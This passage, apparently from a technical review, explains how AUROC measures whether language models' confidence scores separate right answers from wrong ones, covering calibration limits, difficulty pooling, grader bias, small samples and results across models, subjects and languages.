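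| Score with AUROC 0.8 | Errors caught when flagging 10% of right answers | Right answers flagged when catching 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 46% | 54% |
| Right answers more varied (0.78) | 39% | 47% |
| Wrong answers more varied (1.18) | 51% | 58% |
| 60% of errors stand out | 64% | 75% |
| 60% of right answers stand out | 25% | 36% |

No row is best in both columns. If 60% of the errors stand out, someone with little time can find most of them with almost no wasted effort, but the remaining errors look just like right answers. If 60% of the right answers stand out, the score is poor for finding errors in little time but excellent for a system that must never pass on a wrong answer, because the system can accept those answers and send everything else to a person.

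The real models differ less from one another than the artificial scores do, so the equal-variance figures are a reasonable first estimate for scores like these. Anyone with graded answers should read the two rates off the ROC curve at the threshold they plan to use.

### The AUROC of a perfectly calibrated model

An AUROC of 0.8 could be the best possible score for a model that is unsure of many answers and reports its uncertainty accurately, even though the score looks disappointing.

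Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of its answers are right. At confidence p, a share p of the answers are right, so the right answers have density 2p and the wrong ones 2(1 − p). The share of wrong answers with confidence below p is 2p − p². AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer falls below a random right one:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

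This is about 0.83. Cook credits the result to the cardiologist George Diamond, and van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, confirmed it by simulating 100,000 patients whose outcomes matched their risk scores exactly. The model in this example gives each answer a confidence equal to its probability of being right, yet it ranks one pair in six wrongly. These are mostly pairs with similar confidences, such as a wrong answer at 60% and a right one at 50%. A calibrated model must produce some of these pairs, since 40% of its answers at 60% confidence are wrong and half of its answers at 50% are right.

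Suppose a calibrated model gives 90% confidence to half of its answers and 70% to the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, 450 of the 500 at 90% are right, and 350 of the 500 at 70%. Pairing each of the 800 right answers with each of the 200 wrong ones gives 160,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 450 × 150 = 67,500 pairs. Another 75,000 pairs are ties, which each count as half and so add 37,500. The AUROC is 105,000/160,000, or 0.66.

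A general formula covers both cases. If two answers have confidences p and q, with p the higher, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is p(1 − q). The chance of the reverse is q(1 − p). The difference between them is p − q, so what matters is how far apart the confidences are. For any calibrated model with accuracy a,

AUROC = ½ + D / (4a(1 − a))

where D is the average difference between the confidences of two randomly chosen answers. For even spreading, D is 1/3 and a is 1/2, which gives 5/6. In the second example D is 0.1, because half of all pairs differ by 20 points, and a is 0.8.

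| Confidences of a perfectly calibrated model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly near 0% or 100% | 50% | 0.93 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 75% | 0.72 |
| Normal distribution centered on 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% on half, 70% on half | 80% | 0.66 |
| 80% on every answer | 80% | 0.5 |

The first and fourth rows are from van Dalen's simulations, and their values depend on the exact shapes he chose. All the models in the table are equally well calibrated, and the ones with the highest AUROC are those that are rarely uncertain.

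van Dalen concludes that doctors should judge risk scores mainly by calibration. His argument is strong for a patient's ten-year risk of a stroke, which may depend partly on chance events that haven't happened yet. It is weaker for factual answers. Cook notes that perfect calibration and perfect discrimination are possible together only when every true probability is 0 or 1, and gives diagnosis as a case where this may hold, since the patient already has the disease or doesn't. A model's answer is also already right or wrong. Someone with an encyclopedia could give every answer a confidence of 0 or 1 and reach an AUROC of 1. The value of 5/6 is therefore a limit on what this model can achieve with the information it has, and a user can still reasonably want a model with more information.

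### Hard tasks and good self-monitoring

Psychologists found a related limit in people. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, consider someone who guesses on every trial of a two-option task. Half the guesses are right, but only by luck, so the person has no way to tell them from the wrong ones.

The same theory gives an upper limit on AUROC for people or models that do better than chance. Suppose that two options are equally common and that the evidence on each trial is a number. This number is normally distributed around a positive mean for one option and an equally distant negative mean for the other, with the same variance. An ideal observer chooses between the options by the number's sign and bases its confidence on the distance from zero. Its AUROC is 0.80 when it is right 84% of the time, and 0.76 when it is right 80% of the time. On such a task, an AUROC of 0.8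 can mean that a model judges its own answers as well as the evidence allows.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used this theory to adjust for task difficulty. The researchers asked three language models to classify sentences and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. From the ratings, they worked out how well an ideal observer would have to separate the two options to produce the same pattern of confidence. They divided this figure, called meta-d′, by d′, the model's actual separation on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers.

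| Model and task | AUROC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative sentiment | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, spoken or written source | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative sentiment | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, spoken or written source | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GPT-5's AUROC was much lower on the second task, but its ratio barely changed. This suggests that its confidence used the available information about equally well in both tasks, and that the second task provided less of it. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC than Mistral (0.80 versus 0.67) but a lower ratio.

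The adjustment has limits. The models used only part of the five-point scale on the spoken-or-written task, which produces ties and may explain some of the lower AUROC there. The adjustment also requires a choice between two options to compute d′. Cacioli argues that it is therefore not well defined for open-ended questions, and he withdrew results that relied on it from an earlier version of his paper. For most tests of factual knowledge, there is no equally simple way to say what AUROC a model should have reached.

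### Two causes of a low AUROC

A low AUROC can come from uncertainty that the model reports correctly or from errors it makes with full confidence. For example, suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong. The cautious model is the calibrated one above, which assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 70% to the other half. The overconfident model assigns 5% confidence to 63 of its wrong answers and 99% to everything else, including its other 137 errors.

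| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Answers in the top group | 500 | 937 |
| Confidence of the top group | 90% | 99% |
| Error rate of the top group | 10% | 15% |
| Errors in the lower group | 150 of 500 | 63 of 63 |
| AUROC expected from the confidences alone | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The last row uses a method from medical statistics. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020, *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*) draw the ROC curve that a set of probabilities would produce if they were calibrated. Each answer with confidence p counts as a fraction p of a right answer and a fraction 1 − p of a wrong one, so the calculation doesn't use the grades. The analyst then compares this curve with the real one.

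In the paper's example, a risk score has an AUROC of 0.740 in the population for which it was developed. The AUROC falls to 0.641 in a second population where patients are more alike. The expected curve falls too, because the score correctly assigns these patients similar risks. The AUROC also falls to 0.641 in a third population, where the predictor is only half as strongly related to the disease. The expected curve does not fall there, which shows that the score separates patients less well than its predicted risks imply.

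The cautious model is like the score in the second population. Its AUROC is 0.66, as its confidences imply. The overconfident model's confidences imply an AUROC of 0.93, but its actual AUROC is lower because it made 137 errors at 99% confidence. A user can protect against the cautious model's errors by checking the 500 answers it gave at 70% confidence. With the overconfident model, the user can find 63 errors in 63 checks, but the score doesn't help find the rest.

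The expected AUROC can also be lower than the real one. For the ten answers in the previous section, the expected AUROC is 0.67 and the real one is 0.79. The model's confidences all fall between 70% and 95%, a range too narrow to reflect how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Ten answers are far too few to support a conclusion, but the example shows that a gap in either direction is a sign of miscalibration.

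Recalibration can hide the distinction. If a developer lowers the overconfident model's 99% to 85%, the stated confidence matches the group's accuracy, and the expected AUROC drops to 0.65, close to the real one. But the 137 errors still have the same confidence as the 800 right answers, so the user knows that about one in seven of these answers is wrong but can't tell which ones any better than before.

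A low AUROC may also result from the choice of score, and another score from the same model may carry more information about correctness. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "proxy failure" for scores that carry too little of this information to separate right answers from wrong ones. In tests of three reasoning models on mathematics, Del and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 by drawing a second sample and combining stated confidence with agreement between the two samples. An AUROC of 0.8 describes one score on one set of questions, and the model may hold information about its errors that this score does not capture.

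## What can make an AUROC figure misleading?

An AUROC figure depends on the choice of questions, the number of errors, the treatment of ties, the grader and the wording of the prompt, as well as on how well the model judges its answers. These other factors can sometimes change the figure by more than the differences researchers want to measure.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% confidence each and gets 95 right. It then answers 100 hard questions with 40% confidence each and gets 30 right. Within each set, all the confidence scores are equal, so every pair of one right and one wrong answer is a tie and AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the two sets gives 125 right answers and 75 wrong ones, which form 9,375 such pairs.

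| Pair | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to an easy question, wrong answer to a hard one | 6,650 | 6,650 |
| Both answers from the same set | 2,575 | 1,287.5 |
| Right answer to a hard question, wrong answer to an easy one | 150 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,937.5/9,375, or 0.85. All of the improvement over chance comes from separating the easy set from the hard one. The scores don't help find the five errors among the easy questions.

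In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme case with 100,000 questions whose difficulty varied evenly from 0 to 1. A score equal to each question's chance of being answered correctly, regardless of the answer given, had an AUROC of 0.83 (the 5/6 derived in the previous section). Even a random score, set to 1 with that same probability and 0 otherwise, independently of whether the answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.67.

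Real predictors can also do well without seeing an answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations taken after the model had read the question but before it had begun answering. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right better than the model's stated confidence did. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that such a predictor may only learn which subjects a model is bad at, and so wrongly indicate that the model knows nothing about Lincoln. That can't be the whole explanation for the probes in *No Answer Needed*, because they were trained on trivia questions and still worked on quite different sets of factual questions.

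Psychologists face the same problem when they measure how well people judge their own answers. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* reanalyzed a visual experiment with 31 participants. All five measures of this ability were higher when the analysis used a mixture of contrast levels than when it used a single level.

A pooled AUROC is still the right figure for a user whose questions have the same mixture, since knowing which questions are hard is useful. It misleads someone who asks about only one subject, for whom 0.85 may fall to 0.5. Reporting AUROC separately by subject or difficulty would reveal this drop. A stricter test samples several answers to each question and compares right and wrong answers only within the same question. The difficulty score in the simulation would get exactly 0.5 on this test.

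### Few errors

An AUROC figure can be misleading when it is based on few wrong answers. AUROC is the share of right answers that score above a given wrong answer, averaged over all the wrong answers. With nine wrong answers, each accounts for a ninth of the average, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by about 0.11.

The statisticians James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with R right answers and W wrong ones,

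SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

An AUROC can be imprecise when it is computed from few wrong answers. With 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.062, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. This standard error uses Hanley and McNeil's approximations for two probabilities, where A is the AUROC. The chance that two random right answers both outrank a random wrong one, Q₁, is about A/(2 − A), and the chance that one random right answer outranks two random wrong ones, Q₂, is about 2A²/(1 + A).

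Even this estimate is optimistic. The approximation assumes a particular shape for the two sets of scores. Swapping the roles of right and wrong answers gives 0.091, and the equal-width normal distributions of the previous section give 0.076.

Adding right answers hardly reduces the standard error. By the same formula, 900 right answers and 9 wrong ones give a standard error of 0.055, while 900 right and 90 wrong give 0.019. This makes it hard to measure AUROC precisely for strong models, which make few errors on most question sets. A researcher can add harder questions to get more errors, but that brings back the problem of mixed difficulty.

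Meyer and colleagues used 99 questions, of which DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong. Averaging DeepSeek's stated confidence with its sampling agreement raised AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973. To see how much of this gain could be luck, the researchers used the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the questions at random with replacement and recalculates the change. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.029 to +0.086, so the data can't show whether averaging helps.

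### Tied scores

Stated confidences produce many ties, since models reuse a few round numbers. In the earlier example of ten answers, the right answer scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs and ties in 4. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.79, while counting ties as losses gives 0.71 and counting them as wins gives 0.88. A program that sorts the answers and ignores ties can give a different result if the order of the file changes.

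AUROC usually gives half credit when a correct and a wrong answer have the same score. This is fair, but it doesn't show how few thresholds a user has to choose from. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model that stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. A probe on the model's activations reached up to 0.837 on the same questions, so the low figure reflects the stated numbers more than what the model represents internally.

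After fine-tuning, the model gave 5% confidence to 494 answers and 95% to 498, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Of the answers at 95%, 77% were right, compared with 22% of those at 5%. That split is useful, but because those 494 answers all have the same confidence, someone with time to check only a hundred of them would have to pick at random. Cacioli also found no reliable ranking among questions of similar difficulty, which he defined by how many of ten sampled answers were right. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there were few right and wrong answers of similar difficulty to compare. On about 85% of the questions he used for training, the model had been right either every time or never.

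### Graders with the same bias as the score

A grader's random mistakes move AUROC toward 0.5 but don't favor any one confidence score. Mistakes are more misleading when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score.

Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, half of each are right, and its confidence score depends only on length, with short answers scoring higher. The true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the 25 long right answers, the short answers are marked 25 right and 25 wrong, and the long ones 15 right and 35 wrong. The measured AUROC rises to 0.60, although the score still contains no information about correctness.

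Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this in practice when they tested eight confidence methods on four models and four datasets, grading the answers in seven ways. One common grader, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. In its usual form it penalizes long answers, because their extra words don't match anything. Multiplying token probabilities also penalizes long answers, so both scores tend to be low for the same answers. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence score when the grader was based on word overlap, but it ranked last when the grader was a language model.

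As a check, four people graded each of 450 answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.83 to 0.86 with one another and 0.80 to 0.85 with the language-model grader. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, had a kappa of 0. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend language models as graders, though they suspect that these graders could share other biases with stated confidence, such as a preference for a certain writing style.

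A biased grader can also change which model looks best. Cacioli's grading program originally accepted an answer only if it closely matched a listed one, which worked badly for models that answer in full sentences. Comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli then changed it to accept any reply containing a listed answer. The AUROC of Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 0.855 to 0.792, dropping it from first to third of the four models, while no other model's AUROC changed by more than 0.013.

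Checking by hand helps most when there are few errors. Meyer and colleagues' program marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers wrong, but four of them were right and one depended on a disputed fact. The researchers read only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers the program accepted would have stayed in the data as right ones.

### Rewording the prompt or the answer

A confidence score should stay about the same if someone rephrases the request, and change if the answer changes. Xia and colleagues tested this on nine models with five confidence methods, including answer-token probability, P(True) and stated confidence. They used ten versions of the prompt that asks for an answer and seven of the prompt that asks for a confidence score. They also sampled several answers per question and compared scores between answers with the same meaning and between answers with different meanings.

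P(True) had the highest average AUROC but was sensitive to the prompt. For one answer from GPT-4o, P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across prompts, and stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Stated confidence also changed too little when the answer changed. Mistral Large gave answers including "Drama" and "Reggae" when asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, and its stated confidence was between 0.85 and 0.95 for every answer the paper lists.

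These tests measure something different from AUROC. If a new prompt lowers every score by 20 points, a user with a fixed threshold will notice, but AUROC stays the same. A model that gives every answer the same score passes the rephrasing test perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Rewording the request for confidence can also change the ranking. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in three ways. For Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC was 0.959 with the original request, 0.927 with a paraphrase, and 0.909 when they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one. For DeepSeek Flash, the paraphrase raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944. With eight or nine errors per model, a few answers changing places in the ranking could cause shifts of this size, so the results don't show which wording is better. But a researcher who tries several prompts and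 reports the best result will tend to overstate AUROC. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring AUROC on another avoids this.

### Accuracy, meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC does not take into account the share of wrong answers, but it usually rises when a task gets easier, because the evidence that helps a model choose an answer also helps it judge whether that answer is correct. The table shows this for the ideal observer from the previous section. In the table, d′ is the separation between the two options in standard deviations.

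| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The observer uses all its evidence in every row, so the rise from 0.66 to 0.90 comes entirely from the task. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is an attempt to remove this effect. Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative, and it calls 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones positive. A researcher converts these shares into positions on a standard normal curve, 0.99 and −0.99, and subtracts the second from the first to get a d′ of about 2.0.

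Researchers fit meta-d′ to the full set of confidence ratings, but AUROC gives a rough estimate of it. If the model's AUROC is 0.76, an ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.7 to match it. Dividing that by the model's actual d′ of 2.0 gives an M-ratio of 0.85. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) interprets values above 1 as a sign that the confidence draws on information that didn't influence the answer, which could happen if a model keeps reasoning after it answers and before it rates its confidence.

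There is good evidence that the correction works for two-option tasks. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′ across the models and tasks that Servajean and Servajean tested, while the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek didn't differ significantly between tasks. Rahnev (2025), *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compares 17 measures on data from people. On average, AUROC was 2.29 standard deviations higher on the easiest trials than on the hardest, while the M-ratio was 0.18 standard deviations lower, a slight overcorrection.

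The method assumes two options and normally distributed evidence with equal variance. It also assumes roughly constant difficulty, as *How to measure metacognition* stresses. Question sets for language models rarely meet that condition, so the M-ratio doesn't solve the problem of pooling questions of different difficulty. The ratio is also unstable when d′ is close to zero. A low value could mean either that the model lost evidence or only that it used its rating scale inconsistently.

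Rahnev found that people's M-ratios varied a lot from day to day, with a reliability of only 0.42 even with 400 trials per day. Such variation matters less for a model whose weights don't change, but precise estimates still require a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate.

Some researchers apply d′ and meta-d′ to open-ended questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. Cacioli points out that both measures then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 however good the confidence is. He instead measures the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes, which was between 15% and 30% for his four models on TriviaQA. This measure works for any kind of question, but it ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC, and a confidence score that reflects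 only question difficulty can still do well on it.

### Can another model predict the errors equally well?

A high AUROC may come from a model's knowledge of itself or from signs of a question's difficulty that any model could pick up. One way to tell which is to have a second model predict the first model's errors. If the second model does equally well, the AUROC is no evidence of self-knowledge.

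In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The predictions were right 77.6% of the time for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen, and neither model had a noticeable advantage in predicting its own results. These percentages are a poor basis for that conclusion, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be about as accurate.

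Another of their experiments is more convincing because it uses AUROC. They trained a separate model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. Given new questions and Llama3.1-8B's answers, it predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.89, without access to Llama's internal activations. So an AUROC of 0.8 for a model judging its own answers doesn't show that the model has any information about itself that another model couldn't learn.

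The second model should be about as capable as the first. When Xiao and colleagues included the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. A stronger second model can have this advantage even if the first model has some self-knowledge.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of three similarly sized models after each had read a question. On the full sets of factual questions, for two of the models, probes on their own activations predicted their errors no better than the best probe on another model's activations. Gemma-2-9B's own activations did predict its errors better, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, which suggests that they are more informative in general.

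The three models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success also predicts the others' well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions than the other model's. The gain in AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 across four models, including a larger one added as a check. There was no gain on mathematics.

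This selection puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed now points to the wrong answer. The gain is evidence that each model holds some information about its own factual memory, but it overstates how much that information would help on ordinary questions. The probes also read only the question, so they test whether a model can foresee an error, not whether it can recognize one in an answer it has already given. To test recognition, a researcher would give both models the same questions and answers and compare the AUROC of their confidence scores.

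## How well do language models rank their own answers?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knew the answer to a question. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. They did not train either version on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

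| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

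The version trained only on trivia ranked new trivia questions well (AUROC 0.864) but was not far above chance on LAMBADA (0.606) and GSM8K (0.624). It also ranked arithmetic questions well (0.928), but its values there were badly calibrated. The Brier score on arithmetic fell from 0.194 to 0.042 when the training included arithmetic.

These figures measure how well the predictor identified questions that counted as known. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of 30 sampled answers were right, and the predictor wasn't given any answer. Most of the newer studies score a particular answer without any training, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2022.

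### Trivia

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested three such scores on 99 TriviaQA questions. DeepSeek Flash got 90.9% of the questions right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 91.9%.

| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three extra samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

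Sampling agreement was the weakest score for both models because they often repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The table includes too few errors to tell whether stated confidence or P(True) is better, but both are well above 0.8.

A larger test gave much lower figures. *Beyond Calibration* used 750 TriviaQA questions and asked the models to state their confidence after each answer. AUROC was 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.703 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 95% intervals of about ±0.05. The small number of errors in the first test is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

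Grading may explain some of the gap between the two studies. About a third of the DeepSeek answers that Meyer and colleagues' program marked wrong were right or disputed, and *Beyond Calibration* relied on automatic matching for this dataset. If a third of the answers marked wrong are right and have the same distribution of scores as other right answers, a true AUROC of 0.95 would be measured as ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.5, or 0.80. For it to fall to 0.606, about three-quarters of the answers marked wrong would have to be right, which seems too many. The models and prompts also differed, and the two studies don't show how much each difference matters.

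Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Among the 88 claims that a second model and the researchers could check against Wikipedia, AUROC was 0.884. Only five of those claims were false, and one had a confidence of at least 90%.

### Academic and medical questions

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the broadest comparison of stated confidence, covering 33 models and 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The models had to give an answer letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100, without being asked to reason first. The median AUROC was 0.716, and the range ran from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which answered 39% of the questions correctly, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 95% correctly.

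Missing data can distort such figures. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530. The program had recorded a confidence of 50 for 980 answers in which it found no number. Cacioli removed these and a few other unusable records, and the AUROC on the remaining 518 answers was 0.800.

Averaged over the models, AUROC was highest for applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Difficulty doesn't explain this order in any simple way, since the applied questions had the lowest accuracy of the six subject groups (83%).

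Del and colleagues found nearly the opposite on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. They averaged results from three open models that reason at length before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.787 on 1,351 mathematics questions and 0.574 on 1,101 law questions. Working through a problem may give a model better evidence about a mathematical answer than about a legal one. But the full DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering, and in Cacioli's data it ranked its answers best on applied subjects, so the choice of questions may matter as much as the reasoning.

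Some recent models return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six of them on 1,273 questions and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score.

| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | Answers at 90% or above | Share of those that were wrong |
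|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 (0.880–0.920) | 877 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 (0.869–0.918) | 979 | 2.7% |
| Clef | 0.865 (0.837–0.890) | 832 | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 (0.839–0.889) | 1,042 | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 (0.782–0.840) | 1,017 | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 (0.759–0.808) | 199 | 3.0% |

These are among the highest figures from a test with enough errors to measure AUROC well. Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, but Mercury Decide's answers at 90% confidence or above were wrong more than twice as often as Clef's. Kev 4B had the lowest AUROC, but its few high-confidence answers were about as reliable as Clef's.

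### Before and after solving a problem

*Beyond Calibration* also compared confidence before and after an answer on the trivia, 500 mathematics questions from an online forum, and 400 logic puzzles.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 before | GPT-5.4 after | Claude Sonnet 4.6 before | Claude Sonnet 4.6 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
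| Logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

The 95% intervals are about 0.05 either side, except for Sonnet in mathematics, where they are about 0.09. Only Sonnet's change in mathematics is clearly larger than this uncertainty. Before it solved the problems, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which ones it would get right, but after it had written a solution, its AUROC was 0.791. On logic puzzles, Sonnet's AUROC fell after solving and its expected calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, so seeing its own reasoning seems to have made it more confident without improving its judgement.

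The gain in mathematics may come partly from the setup. The study limited responses to 450 tokens, which is short for a difficult problem. If the limit cut off some solutions, Sonnet could have given them low confidence simply because they were unfinished.

A model's confidence can be somewhat informative even on previously unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its confidence separated the conjectures it solved from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.714, although its probabilities were miscalibrated.

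### Drawing more samples

Del and colleagues measured how AUROC changes as a user draws more samples, using 17 tasks with about 13,600 questions in total. When they drew several samples, they scored the most common answer and averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave it. Their combined score is the mean of that average and sampling agreement.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
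|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Sampling agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Sampling agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score with two samples beats either score alone with eight. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. The two scores were also least correlated when there were few samples, so each added more to the other.

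The mathematics average is less precise than it looks because one of its three tasks has only 60 competition problems, on which single-sample AUROC was 0.664 with a standard error of 0.076. On the 1,351 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, AUROC rose from 0.787 with one sample to 0.887 with eight samples and the combined score. The same method raised AUROC in law from 0.574 to only 0.681, so extra samples don't make the ranking reliable in a subject where the models confidently repeat their errors.

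### Other languages

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on AfriMMLU, which has 500 MMLU questions in English and professional translations into 16 African languages. Answer-token probability had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. For stated confidence, the figures were 0.71 and 0.54.

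The models' accuracy in the African languages was half their accuracy in English, so the questions may have been harder for them in those languages. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC of answer-token probability fell to 0.54, lower than in the African languages overall. Grimbly compared the languages on questions that were equally difficult in English. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method, but the models still got fewer of the African versions right. The data therefore can't separate the effect of weaker confidence scores from that of harder questions.

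If a model withholds its least confident answers until its error rate is no higher than in English, it can answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions (95% interval 5.1–10.4%). If it ranked the same answers perfectly, it could answer 50.8%. Machine-translating the questions into English helped a little, raising accuracy by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06 in the eight models Grimbly tested this way.

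*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured P(True) in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The study used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 960 questions from each of three question sets.

| Question set | Mean accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.6% | 0.822 | 0.287 |
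| LSQA, on the culture of each language's speakers | 51.1% | 0.799 | 0.270 |
| MMMLU, a translated MMLU | 52.3% | 0.691 | 0.369 |

Even these fairly small models had an AUROC close to 0.8 on two of the three sets, although all the scores were badly calibrated. AUROC was highest on the set where the models made the most errors, so low accuracy doesn't always mean a poor ranking. Changing the language of the P(True) request changed mean AUROC by at most 0.02, but it could change individual scores much more. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the request was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

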